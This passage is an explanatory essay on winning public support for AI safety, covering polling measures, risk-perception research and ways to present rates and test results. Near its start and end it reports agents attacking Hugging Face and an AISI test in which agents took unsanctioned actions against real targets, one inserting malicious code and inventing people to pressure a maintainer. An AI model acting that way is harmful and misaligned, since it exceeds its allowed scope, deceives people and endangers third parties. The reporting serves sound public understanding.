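# Building public support for AI safety when the risks cannot be seen directly

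## What it means for an AI risk to be invisible

AI safety is the branch of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It covers risks ranging from faulty decisions and criminal misuse to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The most severe are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Many of the measures the field proposes, such as compulsory testing or limits on development, must be passed by legislators who answer to voters, but most voters have never witnessed these harms. The risks are invisible in the sense that people cannot notice them in their own lives and know of them only through statistics, incident reports or tests.

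### Statistics, incidents and tests

Some AI risks, such as job loss, are visible only in aggregate figures. A graduate who is rejected for a first office job cannot tell whether the employer gave the work to software, preferred another candidate or lost a contract. A pattern appears when economists compare large numbers of workers, as in research on the employment gap between young people in AI-exposed jobs and their peers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues for mobilising the public on AI, cites such research as an early sign that AI is displacing entry-level staff, though a critic could accept the figures and still dispute the cause.

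A rare incident affects someone directly, but almost everyone else learns of it second-hand. When OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the public depended on companies, investigators and reporters to learn what the agents had done. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* traces much of that autumn's alarm among industry insiders to incidents in which agents acted in ways their handlers had not intended. One incident proves that an event is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate how often such events happen.

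An evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, may reveal a danger before anyone is harmed. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, placed a model in a simulated network and counted the runs in which it attacked targets outside its assigned task. Readers can draw conclusions about the real world from that count only if they believe that behaviour in the simulation predicts behaviour outside it. Few voters or legislators can make that technical judgement unaided.

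Ron Roux, an educator in Westfield, Massachusetts, can by contrast picture what he objects to without an evaluation. He lives a mile from the proposed site of a data centre, which would house computers that run AI systems. According to WAMC's *As Westfield data center permit vote looms, UMass poll shows souring national opinions*, he objected to 13 generators that would burn, by his figures, 130,000 gallons of diesel over six months. About a hundred trades workers rallied for the project, which its developer says would bring as many as 2,000 construction jobs. They were also responding to something they could picture.

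People also encounter AI on their screens. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in a 2026 survey, 72% of US adults had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Parents can see a child confide in a chatbot. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on, 52% of parents worried that their children might form a friendship with an AI, and 69% worried about a romantic relationship.

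How much of an AI risk is visible depends on the observer. A parent can see one child's conversations with an AI system but not how often children in general are harmed. A neighbour may hear a data centre's cooling fans but have no way of knowing what the models inside can do. Visibility also does not indicate the size of a risk, since people can notice minor nuisances and miss grave dangers, and some suspected hidden dangers turn out not to exist.

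### Concern, salience, policy support and mobilisation

The claim that "the public is worried about AI" can mean several things. Concern is the share of people who say, when asked, that a risk worries them. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people name or vote on. Policy support is agreement with a specific rule or measure described in a survey. Mobilisation is action taken because of the issue, such as contacting a representative, donating, protesting or voting.

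A hypothetical electorate of 1,000 people shows how much these can differ. The rule in the third row applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

| Measure | Question to the 1,000 voters | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Does it worry you that people could lose control of AI? | 600 say yes |
| Salience | Which two issues matter most to you? | 60 name AI |
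| Policy support | Should the law require independent tests before the release of a frontier model? | 700 agree |
| Mobilisation | Have you taken any action over AI in the past year? | 20 have |

The groups also don't fit neatly inside one another. Suppose that 250 of the 700 who back testing aren't worried at all and just think the rule is sensible, like lift inspections. Then only 450 of the 600 worried voters back it. The other 150 don't, perhaps because they expect it to fail. Suppose too that 15 of the 60 who name AI as a top issue want the country to build it faster, and that 14 of the 20 who acted went to a meeting to oppose a data centre and have never thought about loss of control.

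Suppose a documentary frightens another 100 people, raising concern from 600 to 700. If none of them ranks AI above rent or health care, salience stays at 60 and the local legislator hears from the same 20 people as before. Suppose instead that a developer buys a field at the edge of town, and the number of people contacting the legislator rises from 20 to 80 within a month while concern about loss of control stays the same. A researcher who measured only concern would accurately report a large effect in the first case and none in the second, but the legislator could not use either result to predict how many letters to expect.

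Real surveys show the same kind of gap. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Thinking extinction likely is close to being concerned about it, but not the same. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves only about 2% who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI as a top issue, so most of the voters who ranked AI highly must have had other reasons.

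Even when two polls both measure salience, the wording of their questions can make the results very different. Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In its *Most Important Problem* table for September 2026, which has no separate line for AI, 1% named the "advancement of computers/technology". Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in the NBC exit poll at the November midterms called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure was much easier to reach because the exit poll mentioned AI to voters, included data centres with it and did not make them choose between it and inflation.

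Support for AI policy is just as sensitive to how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, found that just under two-thirds of US adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Eleven months later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted AI stopped completely, and the common preference was to slow it down. A conditional pause attracts people who would reject a full stop. Broader questions reveal less about which policies people support. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 65% of respondents said that government had done "too little" to regulate AI, a view compatible with almost any bill to regulate it.

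Mobilisation can succeed with very small numbers of people. David Batts, aged 69, lives about a mile from a proposed data centre site in Edgecombe County, North Carolina. In December 2025 he warned the county commissioners that residents would run candidates against them, and in March he defeated a four-term incumbent in the Democratic primary. He received 337 votes, according to WHQR's *Opposition to data centers is 'catching a fire' across North Carolina* (2026). Opposition to data centres is also widespread nationally. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) cites a survey in which 75% of registered voters opposed one near their community, and a count of more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned construction. Support gathered around a visible effect may not carry over to an invisible one, and much of the strategy of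 safety campaigns depends on whether it does.

### Who tries to influence opinion

Irreplaceable, a US campaign for AI regulation, is betting that it does carry over. Its website lists lost jobs, children's safety and electricity bills alongside the accusation that technology executives are building a "doomsday machine". It called a *National Walkout to Freeze AI* for 20 October 2026 with 18 partner organisations, including Public Citizen, National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement. Most of the partners work mainly on other causes. At the start of December it launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

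Researchers supply much of the evidence, and some also argue for a policy. In October, more than two dozen academics proposed a pause of about ten years in training frontier models, which governments would enforce by requiring chips that can run existing models but cannot train new ones. In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi prints the text and stresses that it asks for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

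AI companies and their leaders are funding opposing political groups. According to election filings reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action, a group in favour of stricter oversight, had raised by September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz fund Leading the Future, which wants light national rules. Meta has funded its own committees for state contests. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that Leading the Future decided early to run advertisements on issues such as immigration and economic opportunity, even if that meant leaving AI out. A victory won with such advertisements is weak evidence of what voters think of AI.

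Local opponents of data centres usually start with concerns about land, water, noise and secrecy. Blaine Halverson, who founded Uniting West Wisconsin, wants local governments to write tougher ordinances before developers arrive. He told WXPR's *In a big way, data centers are underwater with the public* (2026) that many residents are using the words "data center" for the first time. Building unions often support data centres, as does President Trump, who has written that only communities content to be "backwards and poor" should refuse them.

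### Whether to seek public support at all

Advocates of a mass movement are concerned about how policy is made when the public pays little attention. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions are then the main influence on the outcome. They expect the technology lobby's power and the Trump administration's attitude to technology to produce policy that favours faster development unless the public mobilises on a large scale. One participant in The Argument's discussion of its poll feared that waiting for opinion to shift by itself might mean waiting for a disaster. In The Nation's *Freeze AI!* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely takes as his model the early 1980s campaign for a US–Soviet nuclear freeze, which drew an estimated million people to a single rally against a war that had not happened. Phil Aroneanu, the director of Irreplaceable, adds that Congress is slow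 and a pause would give it time to write good law.

Sceptics reply first that the catastrophe is unproven. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite research in which both experts and the public consider catastrophic outcomes unlikely. They also cite a German study that found no sizeable effect of AI on workers' well-being or mental health between 2000 and 2020, though chatbots were not yet widely used then.

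Other criticism targets the proposed remedies. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts that AI carries immense risks but denies that the safety movement's proposals can reduce them. Its main example is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Five recognised states had the bomb when the treaty took effect and four more have acquired it since, though that record cannot show how many would have done so without a treaty. *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (Rothman, 2026) attacks the campaigners' favourite precedent by quoting Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". Leading the Future warns of surrendering America's technological lead. Another difficulty applies even for people who support regulation. Jerusalem Demsas, editor of The Argument, observes that people who endorse a universal basic income in a poll may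 have $15,000 or $50,000 in mind, and a mandate that vague lets whoever drafts the policy decide what it means.

Whether to wait for proof of harm before regulating AI depends largely on how the harm would arrive. If AI failures start small and people learn from each one, waiting does little damage, and early laws may lock in the wrong rule. If the first grave failure cannot be undone, proof will come too late to use. Opinion polls cannot show which is the case, because they measure what people think about AI rather than how it would fail. In the September poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), for example, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

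### What each kind of evidence can show

Psychologists have identified habits of judgement through experiments, such as the tendency to estimate how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, but most of these experiments concern risks other than AI. Researchers have also tested whether readers understand a rate or a trend better in one form than in another, though better understanding may lower worry as well as raise it. The evidence on how whole societies came to act, over decades, on dangers they could not see comes from historical cases, which each had many causes and cannot be rerun.

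Polls measure concern, salience or policy support on one date and with one wording. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign texts to respondents, so they can attribute differences in the answers to the texts. People often answer minutes after reading, so these experiments usually can't show whether the effects last. Message tests measure which messages people prefer. Trippenbach and colleagues, for example, showed people four messages at a time and had them pick the most and the least compelling. A message can rank last in such a test and still change the minds of those who read it.

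Surveys taken before and after the events of 2026 capture reactions to real news at full scale, but without a comparison group they cannot show how opinion would have changed if the Hugging Face attack had not happened. Legislators' conduct is the evidence closest to the result that campaigners and their opponents are fighting over, but a roll call does not show whether members of Congress voted because of constituents, donors, party leaders or private conviction.

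## What psychology says about judging unseen risks

A hazard that people cannot see may frighten them more than one they face every day. Car crashes kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. Psychologists have studied such mismatches since the 1970s, and their findings suggest that invisibility alone does not explain why few voters rank AI among their main concerns.

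### Dread and the unknown

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, an early landmark of the psychometric paradigm, which measures perceived risk with rating scales. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some of them ranked the items by the risk of dying, gave the least risky a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone also rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

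- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert it
- how new it is
- whether it kills people singly or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers averaged the answers into a grid of 30 hazards by nine qualities, then used factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding scales that rise and fall together. Hazards that respondents thought catastrophic also tended to be the ones they dreaded and thought fatal, so a single "dread" score could replace all three qualities. A second score, "unknown" risk, combined how new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood a hazard seemed. The two scores place each hazard on a map. Respondents rated nuclear power at or near the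 worst end of almost every scale, while X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, alarmed them much less.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, reran the study online with 83 Americans, the same 30 items and nearly the same wording. Average risk ratings were 77 for handguns, 64 for nuclear power, 50 for motor vehicles and 20 for vaccinations. The ranking barely changed in almost 40 years, and both factors reappeared, with dread more important than before. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, added newer worries such as fake news and again found both factors in the average ratings of 382 people. Individual answers supported the pattern only modestly.

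That last result helps with a dispute about how much the model explains. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* objects that the model leaves most of the variance in perceived risk unexplained, and that repeating a misleading method many times does not make it valid. By contrast, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, found that the nine scales accounted for about 82% of the variance in average risk ratings across 1,004 sources of risk. Averaging hides disagreement between people, so a model can correctly predict that a population will fear nuclear power more than X-rays and still be poor at predicting which of two neighbours fears nuclear power.

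The division into two factors is also less secure than textbooks suggest. In Hussain and colleagues' data, one factor close to dread explained most of the variation, and newness correlated with it at least as strongly as with the second factor. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) reports that lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for half the risks it covered. Those two qualities best describe losing control of AI.

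Artificial intelligence was among the 1,004 sources of risk rated for *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, but data collection ended on 10 October 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Each entry was only one or two words long, so respondents judged "artificial intelligence" as a whole, without separating chatbots from loss of control. Later studies of AI used different scales. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 1,110 members of the public and 119 experts rated 71 AI scenarios on probability, risk, benefit and value, but not on dread or the unknown. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people valued a scenario according to its perceived risks and benefits, not how likely they thought it was.

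So where loss of control belongs on the map is an inference. Its description puts it near nuclear power, because it is new, involuntary, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood. *High impact low probability events* places rare catastrophes in general in that region and describes them as highly threatening to the public. Slovic reported in 1987 that people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. If AI follows the pattern, pollsters who raise the subject should find plenty of concern and policy support, and they do. The pattern does not imply high salience, because respondents in these studies had to judge every hazard on the list and never had to weigh one against everyday concerns such as rent.

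Perceived usefulness, by contrast, may make AI seem less risky. People who think a technology is beneficial usually think it is safer too, and Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a very strong inverse relationship between perceived benefit and perceived risk. Someone who relies on an AI assistant at work might therefore judge AI in general less risky, even though the assistant's usefulness is little evidence of whether a more capable system could escape control.

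### Vivid examples and named victims

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1973) played people recorded lists of 39 names, in which either the men or the women were famous. The famous group was always one name smaller, but of 99 listeners asked whether a list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the famous group. Stuart McKelvie (1997) found a similar effect of fame, although Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues (1998) could not confirm the original finding about the position of letters in words. The habit seems to affect how people judge danger too. Americans in a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed roughly fifteen times as many.

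An AI harm with a memorable story should therefore seem more common than it is. Trippenbach and colleagues make this argument about Adam Raine, a teenager whose suicide led to a lawsuit over his conversations with a chatbot. They report that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of AI-related suicides spread in late August 2025. The timing fits, but searches don't measure how common people think such deaths are. No loss-of-control catastrophe has happened for people to remember, so their images of one come from films such as *The Terminator*. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that these images lead audiences to treat the danger as fiction.

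A story about one child might also work through the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a particular person than to a statistical group. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to complete a survey, then invited them to donate some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story appeared to reduce donations.

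The result has not held up well. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,004 people and found no advantage for the identified girl. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) had pooled earlier studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05. A well-told case may still hold a reader's attention or show how a harm happens, but the lack of a named victim is a weak explanation for why so few people act on warnings about extinction.

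### Distance

Something is psychologically distant when it seems far away in time or space, unlikely, or a matter for other people. In experiments by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope (1998), students tended to describe everyday activities set next year by their purpose and those set tomorrow by the steps involved. Such results led the two psychologists to develop construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things. On this account, people would think of a danger to humanity some years away as a general idea and make few practical plans for it.

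Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2015) combined many experiments on the theory and found a moderate effect. Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected that literature for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, and concluded that both the evidence and the size of the effect had been substantially overstated.

Evidence on AI itself is mixed. Clearer Thinking, a website about decision-making, asked people how concerned they were about AI's effects on their own lives and on society. It found that 43% were more concerned about society and only 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. The average gap was modest, 0.52 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Respondents placed AI's harms at some distance from themselves, but 55% still expressed high concern about society. Distance in time may matter more. The University of Zurich reports that most people worry more about AI's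 immediate risks than about a future threat to humanity, though this may be because they think the immediate risks are more likely.

### Large numbers

William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Slovic uses the term psychophysical numbing for a similar effect with human deaths, in which people feel each additional death less than the one before. But Richard Carson (1997) reviewed surveys of this type and found that in most of them, people did respond to scale to some extent.

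Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked British and American participants to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants thought extinction should be prevented, but most saw a larger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% and 100% dead. More participants judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences.

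The majority's answer is not necessarily a sign of numbing, because the first step kills four times as many of the people alive at the time as the second. Extinction is uniquely bad only if one also counts the generations who would never exist, and reasonable people disagree about how much those count. A campaigner who moves from "most of us could die" to "all of us could die" may therefore gain little extra concern, even from an audience that grasps the number.

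### How alarm spreads

Few people form a view of a hazard alone. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) asked why some risks that experts consider minor provoke strong public concern and serious social and economic harm. They proposed that journalists, scientists, officials, campaign groups and friends act as "stations" that pass on information about a hazard and strengthen or weaken the alarm. The public's response can then lead to lawsuits, new rules or a collapse in sales. Radon, a radioactive gas that collects in homes, is the usual example of a hazard that causes little alarm.

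Their paper set out a framework and contained no experiment. Robert Jagiello and Thomas Hills (2018) later tested one part of it, using chains of eight people. The first person read a balanced text about either nuclear power or food additives and wrote a message for the second, who wrote one for the third, and so on. Messages contained more negative statements further down the chain, especially those about nuclear power, the more dreaded topic. Showing people the original text again did not remove the bias.

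For AI, this suggests that an incident report could sound more alarming with each retelling, even if the laboratory and the first reporter describe the incident accurately. The framework is less useful for forecasting, because it allows for both amplification and attenuation. After an AI incident, an analyst could explain either public panic or indifference by pointing to amplifying or attenuating stations. To predict the reaction, the analyst would need to say beforehand which stations would carry the story and what interest each had in it.

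### Growth that people underestimate

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975) showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the last, so the correct answer is roughly 22,000. About two-thirds of participants gave less than a tenth of that. This tendency to underestimate compounding is called exponential growth bias. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that found the bias even among highly educated people who knew about it.

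Suppose that an AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and that this task length doubles every four months. After *m* months, the task length is 2^(*m*/4) hours. Someone who notices that the first four months added one hour, and assumes that every later four months will do the same, will forecast only 1 + *m*/4 hours.

| Months from now | Doubling every four months | First step extended in a straight line |
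|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 20 | 32 hours | 6 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 7 hours |

After eight months the forecasts differ by only one hour, so an observer could easily mistake one trend for the other. After two years the doubling forecast exceeds a standard working week, while the straight-line forecast is still under one working day.

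In Wagenaar and Sagaria's task, the pattern in the numbers determined the answer, but AI progress may not keep doubling. A voter who expects 10 hours after two years may have misjudged the arithmetic, or may have understood it and expect progress to slow. A poll that records only the forecast doesn't show which.

Correcting people's underestimates of exponential growth can change their support for a policy, at least in an emergency. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast (2020) found that Americans underestimated how fast infections would multiply, and that correcting the error increased their support for social distancing. But infections were already being counted every day, and each one was plainly bad. A voter who learns that the length of tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially still has to decide whether this makes AI dangerous or just more useful.

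### Whether fear of death makes extinction messages fail

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth (growth bias) and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. They expect that, once the initial shock wears off, most people will dismiss a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

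The argument about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that people cope with the fear of dying by defending their culture's values and their own self-esteem. In one of the studies behind it, by Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues (1989), 22 municipal judges in Tucson, Arizona, set bail for a hypothetical woman accused of prostitution. Those who had first answered questions about their own death set an average of $455, compared with $50 for the others. The difference is large, but it concerns the punishment of a stranger. The study did not test whether the judges would ignore a warning about a danger.

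In a later experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues (1994) asked American students to write about either their own death or a neutral topic, then to rate the writers of two essays, one praising the United States and one criticising it. Thinking about death strengthened the preference for the patriotic writer. *Many Labs 4* (Richard Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated this test in 21 laboratories with 2,220 participants. The effect did not appear in the laboratories that followed advice from the original researchers or in those that designed their own version.

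Defenders of the theory have not conceded. Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Tom Pyszczynski (2020) argued from an early version of the results that the team had departed from its registered plan by including laboratories with too few participants. Without those laboratories, they found the effect in the ones that had followed the original researchers' advice. Julia Haaf and colleagues (2020) then reanalysed the data under many different exclusion rules and found that the evidence mostly counted against the effect. Hundreds of published experiments have reported positive results, although the same publication bias may have inflated them. At best the effect is fragile, which makes it a weak basis for predicting how most of the public will react to a slogan.

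However, a meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), covering more than 27,000 participants, found that appeals to fear had, on average, a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The appeals worked better when they told people what to do about the danger. Most concerned health risks that individuals can reduce themselves, for instance by stopping smoking. An individual has no comparable way to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, so a sense of helplessness might explain inaction better than a refusal to think about death.

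The argument also fits poorly with the authors' own example. They say that reminders of death drive people away, but also that the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, drew extraordinary public interest. Perhaps people can face another person's death more easily than their own. The authors would need to show this, since a parent who reads about him may well think of losing a child.

Their third mechanism starts from a more reliable finding. Timothy Rogers and colleagues (1977) had people judge adjectives by the look, sound or meaning of the word, or by whether it described them. People remembered the adjectives best when they had judged whether the words described them. Cynthia Symons and Blair Johnson (1997) confirmed this self-reference effect across 129 studies. But the effect is on memory, so a voter could remember a message about jobs better than one about extinction and still find neither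 persuasive. And the respondents who worried more about society than themselves evidently did not need a personal stake to be concerned.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, also poses a difficulty for the idea that people avoid reminders of their own death, because it showed mass death and still engaged the public. Trippenbach and colleagues reply in a footnote that Hiroshima and the bombing of European cities had made such destruction part of people's experience. That may explain why viewers could relate to the film, but not why they didn't avoid it.

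### Established effects and plausible explanations

The psychometric ratings, availability and growth bias have the best support, because researchers have found each of them repeatedly with different materials. Insensitivity to large numbers is also well documented, though its strength varies. Construal level theory and the identifiable victim effect look much weaker after replication or correction for publication bias, and mortality avoidance has the poorest record. Social amplification remains a useful description, and experiments partly support it.

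Even the best-supported of these effects is only a plausible explanation of how the public responds to AI. Low mobilisation could equally mean that people think extinction is improbable, see nothing useful to do or care more about their bills. Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction ranked last among 18 messages, but they recorded only which messages people preferred, not why, so the ranking doesn't show which explanation is right. A direct test would measure the proposed cause along with the response. For example, if growth bias is the cause, people who learn to calculate the doubling correctly should respond more strongly to a warning about AI than people who receive the same warning without the lesson.

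## How to state rates, trends and test results

A lesson in arithmetic may correct people's forecasts of exponential growth, but few newspaper readers will get one. Writers can still choose how they state a number. Most experiments on that choice come from medicine and concern screening tests or side effects, so their results apply to AI only if readers handle numbers about AI in a similar way.

### Counts, percentages and relative risks

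Suppose a company uses a monitor to watch its AI agents. One run in 1,000 involves misbehaviour. The monitor flags 90% of those runs, but also 5% of the harmless ones. Many people would say that a flagged run has about a 90% chance of involving misbehaviour.

The chance that a flagged run involved misbehaviour is easier to work out with natural frequencies, which are counts that all start from one group of cases. Of 10,000 runs, 10 involve misbehaviour. The monitor flags 9 of these and about 500 of the 9,990 harmless runs. Only 9 of the roughly 509 flagged runs, less than 2%, therefore involve misbehaviour.

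Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors problems of this kind about medical tests. The doctors were right 10% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) pooled two decades of similar experiments and found lower success rates, 4% with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies help a great deal, but about three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong with them.

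A risk can also feel more dangerous when it is stated as a count instead of a percentage. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. When the clinicians read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, 41% refused. Slovic argues that a count makes people picture the violent patients.

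People also tend to notice the number of victims more than the size of the group. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated cancer riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is almost twice as high. Anyone comparing two rates should use the same denominator for both.

The same change can sound much larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. If a treatment lowers deaths from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, it halves the risk but spares one person in 1,000. Elie Akl and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 studies of different ways to present risks. People understood the relative and absolute versions about equally well, but they judged the relative version larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, and more persuasive, by 0.66 standard deviations.

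In 1995 British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers later estimated that the scare led to 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

### Comparisons and graphs

Many official leaflets place an unfamiliar hazard on a risk ladder, a vertical scale that shows it among better-known risks. Peter Sandman, Neil Weinstein and Paul Miller (1994) tested ladders for radon and asbestos. People found the same level of risk more threatening when it appeared higher on the page, so a designer can raise or lower alarm by choosing where the scale begins and ends.

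Experts are also poor at guessing which comparisons people will accept. A manual for chemical companies sorted risk comparisons from acceptable to objectionable. Emilie Roth and colleagues (1990) showed 14 of its examples to four groups and found no correlation between the groups' judgements and the manual's.

Comparisons are harder still for existential risk, because the number may not be a frequency. In a 2023 New York Times essay, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. The figure came from a survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 10% to a question about extinction through loss of control and 5% to a more general question about extinction. Aviation engineers can check an estimate against millions of flights, whereas the AI researchers were giving a personal judgement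 about something that has never happened. The comparison conveys how seriously some researchers take the danger, but it makes their estimate seem more precise than it is.

Graphs help most when they show the whole group. An icon array does this with a grid of symbols, one for each person or case, and shows the affected ones in a different colour. Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer (2009) found that these grids improved accuracy, including among people who are poor with numbers. Eric Stone, Frank Yates and Andrew Parker (1997) found that people would pay more for a safer product when drawings of only those harmed replaced the figures.

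The choice of axis can affect how well people understand a trend. Charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic axis, on which each step up multiplies the value by a fixed amount, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Alessandro Romano and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same Covid-19 deaths on either a logarithmic or an ordinary axis, then asked in which of two weeks more people had died. Of those shown the ordinary axis, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% of those shown the logarithmic one. But when Semra Sevi and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison in Canada, the axis made no difference to support for confinement. A clearer chart of AI progress might therefore improve understanding without changing support for policy.

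### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

Campaigners and officials sometimes leave out a margin of error because they fear seeming unsure. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on topics such as unemployment, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a remark that the true number could be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

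Words for probability are also imprecise. The UN's climate panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but when David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave volunteers sentences from its reports, many took the phrase to mean a much lower probability.

The kind of uncertainty scientists admit matters more than whether they admit any. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed experiments on science communication and found that error ranges usually had neutral or positive effects, while reports of disagreement among experts tended to have negative ones. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) found that Americans trusted scientists more when their sea-level forecasts gave a best and worst case along with the most likely outcome. This gain in trust disappeared when the scientists added that storm surges made the full damage impossible to predict.

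AI researchers can usually give a range for what happened in a test, but they often can't say how the result would apply outside it. That second uncertainty is closer to the kind that cancelled the gain in Howe's study. A writer who omits it may keep more of the reader's trust for a while, but will give a false impression.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

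Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. If AISI repeated the test, the share would vary by chance, so a careful report gives a range. Call the underlying rate *p*. In 122 independent runs, the observed share will usually fall within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The plausible values of *p* are therefore those for which

|0.082 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/122)

Solving for *p* gives a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in roughly 95 of 100 repeated experiments.

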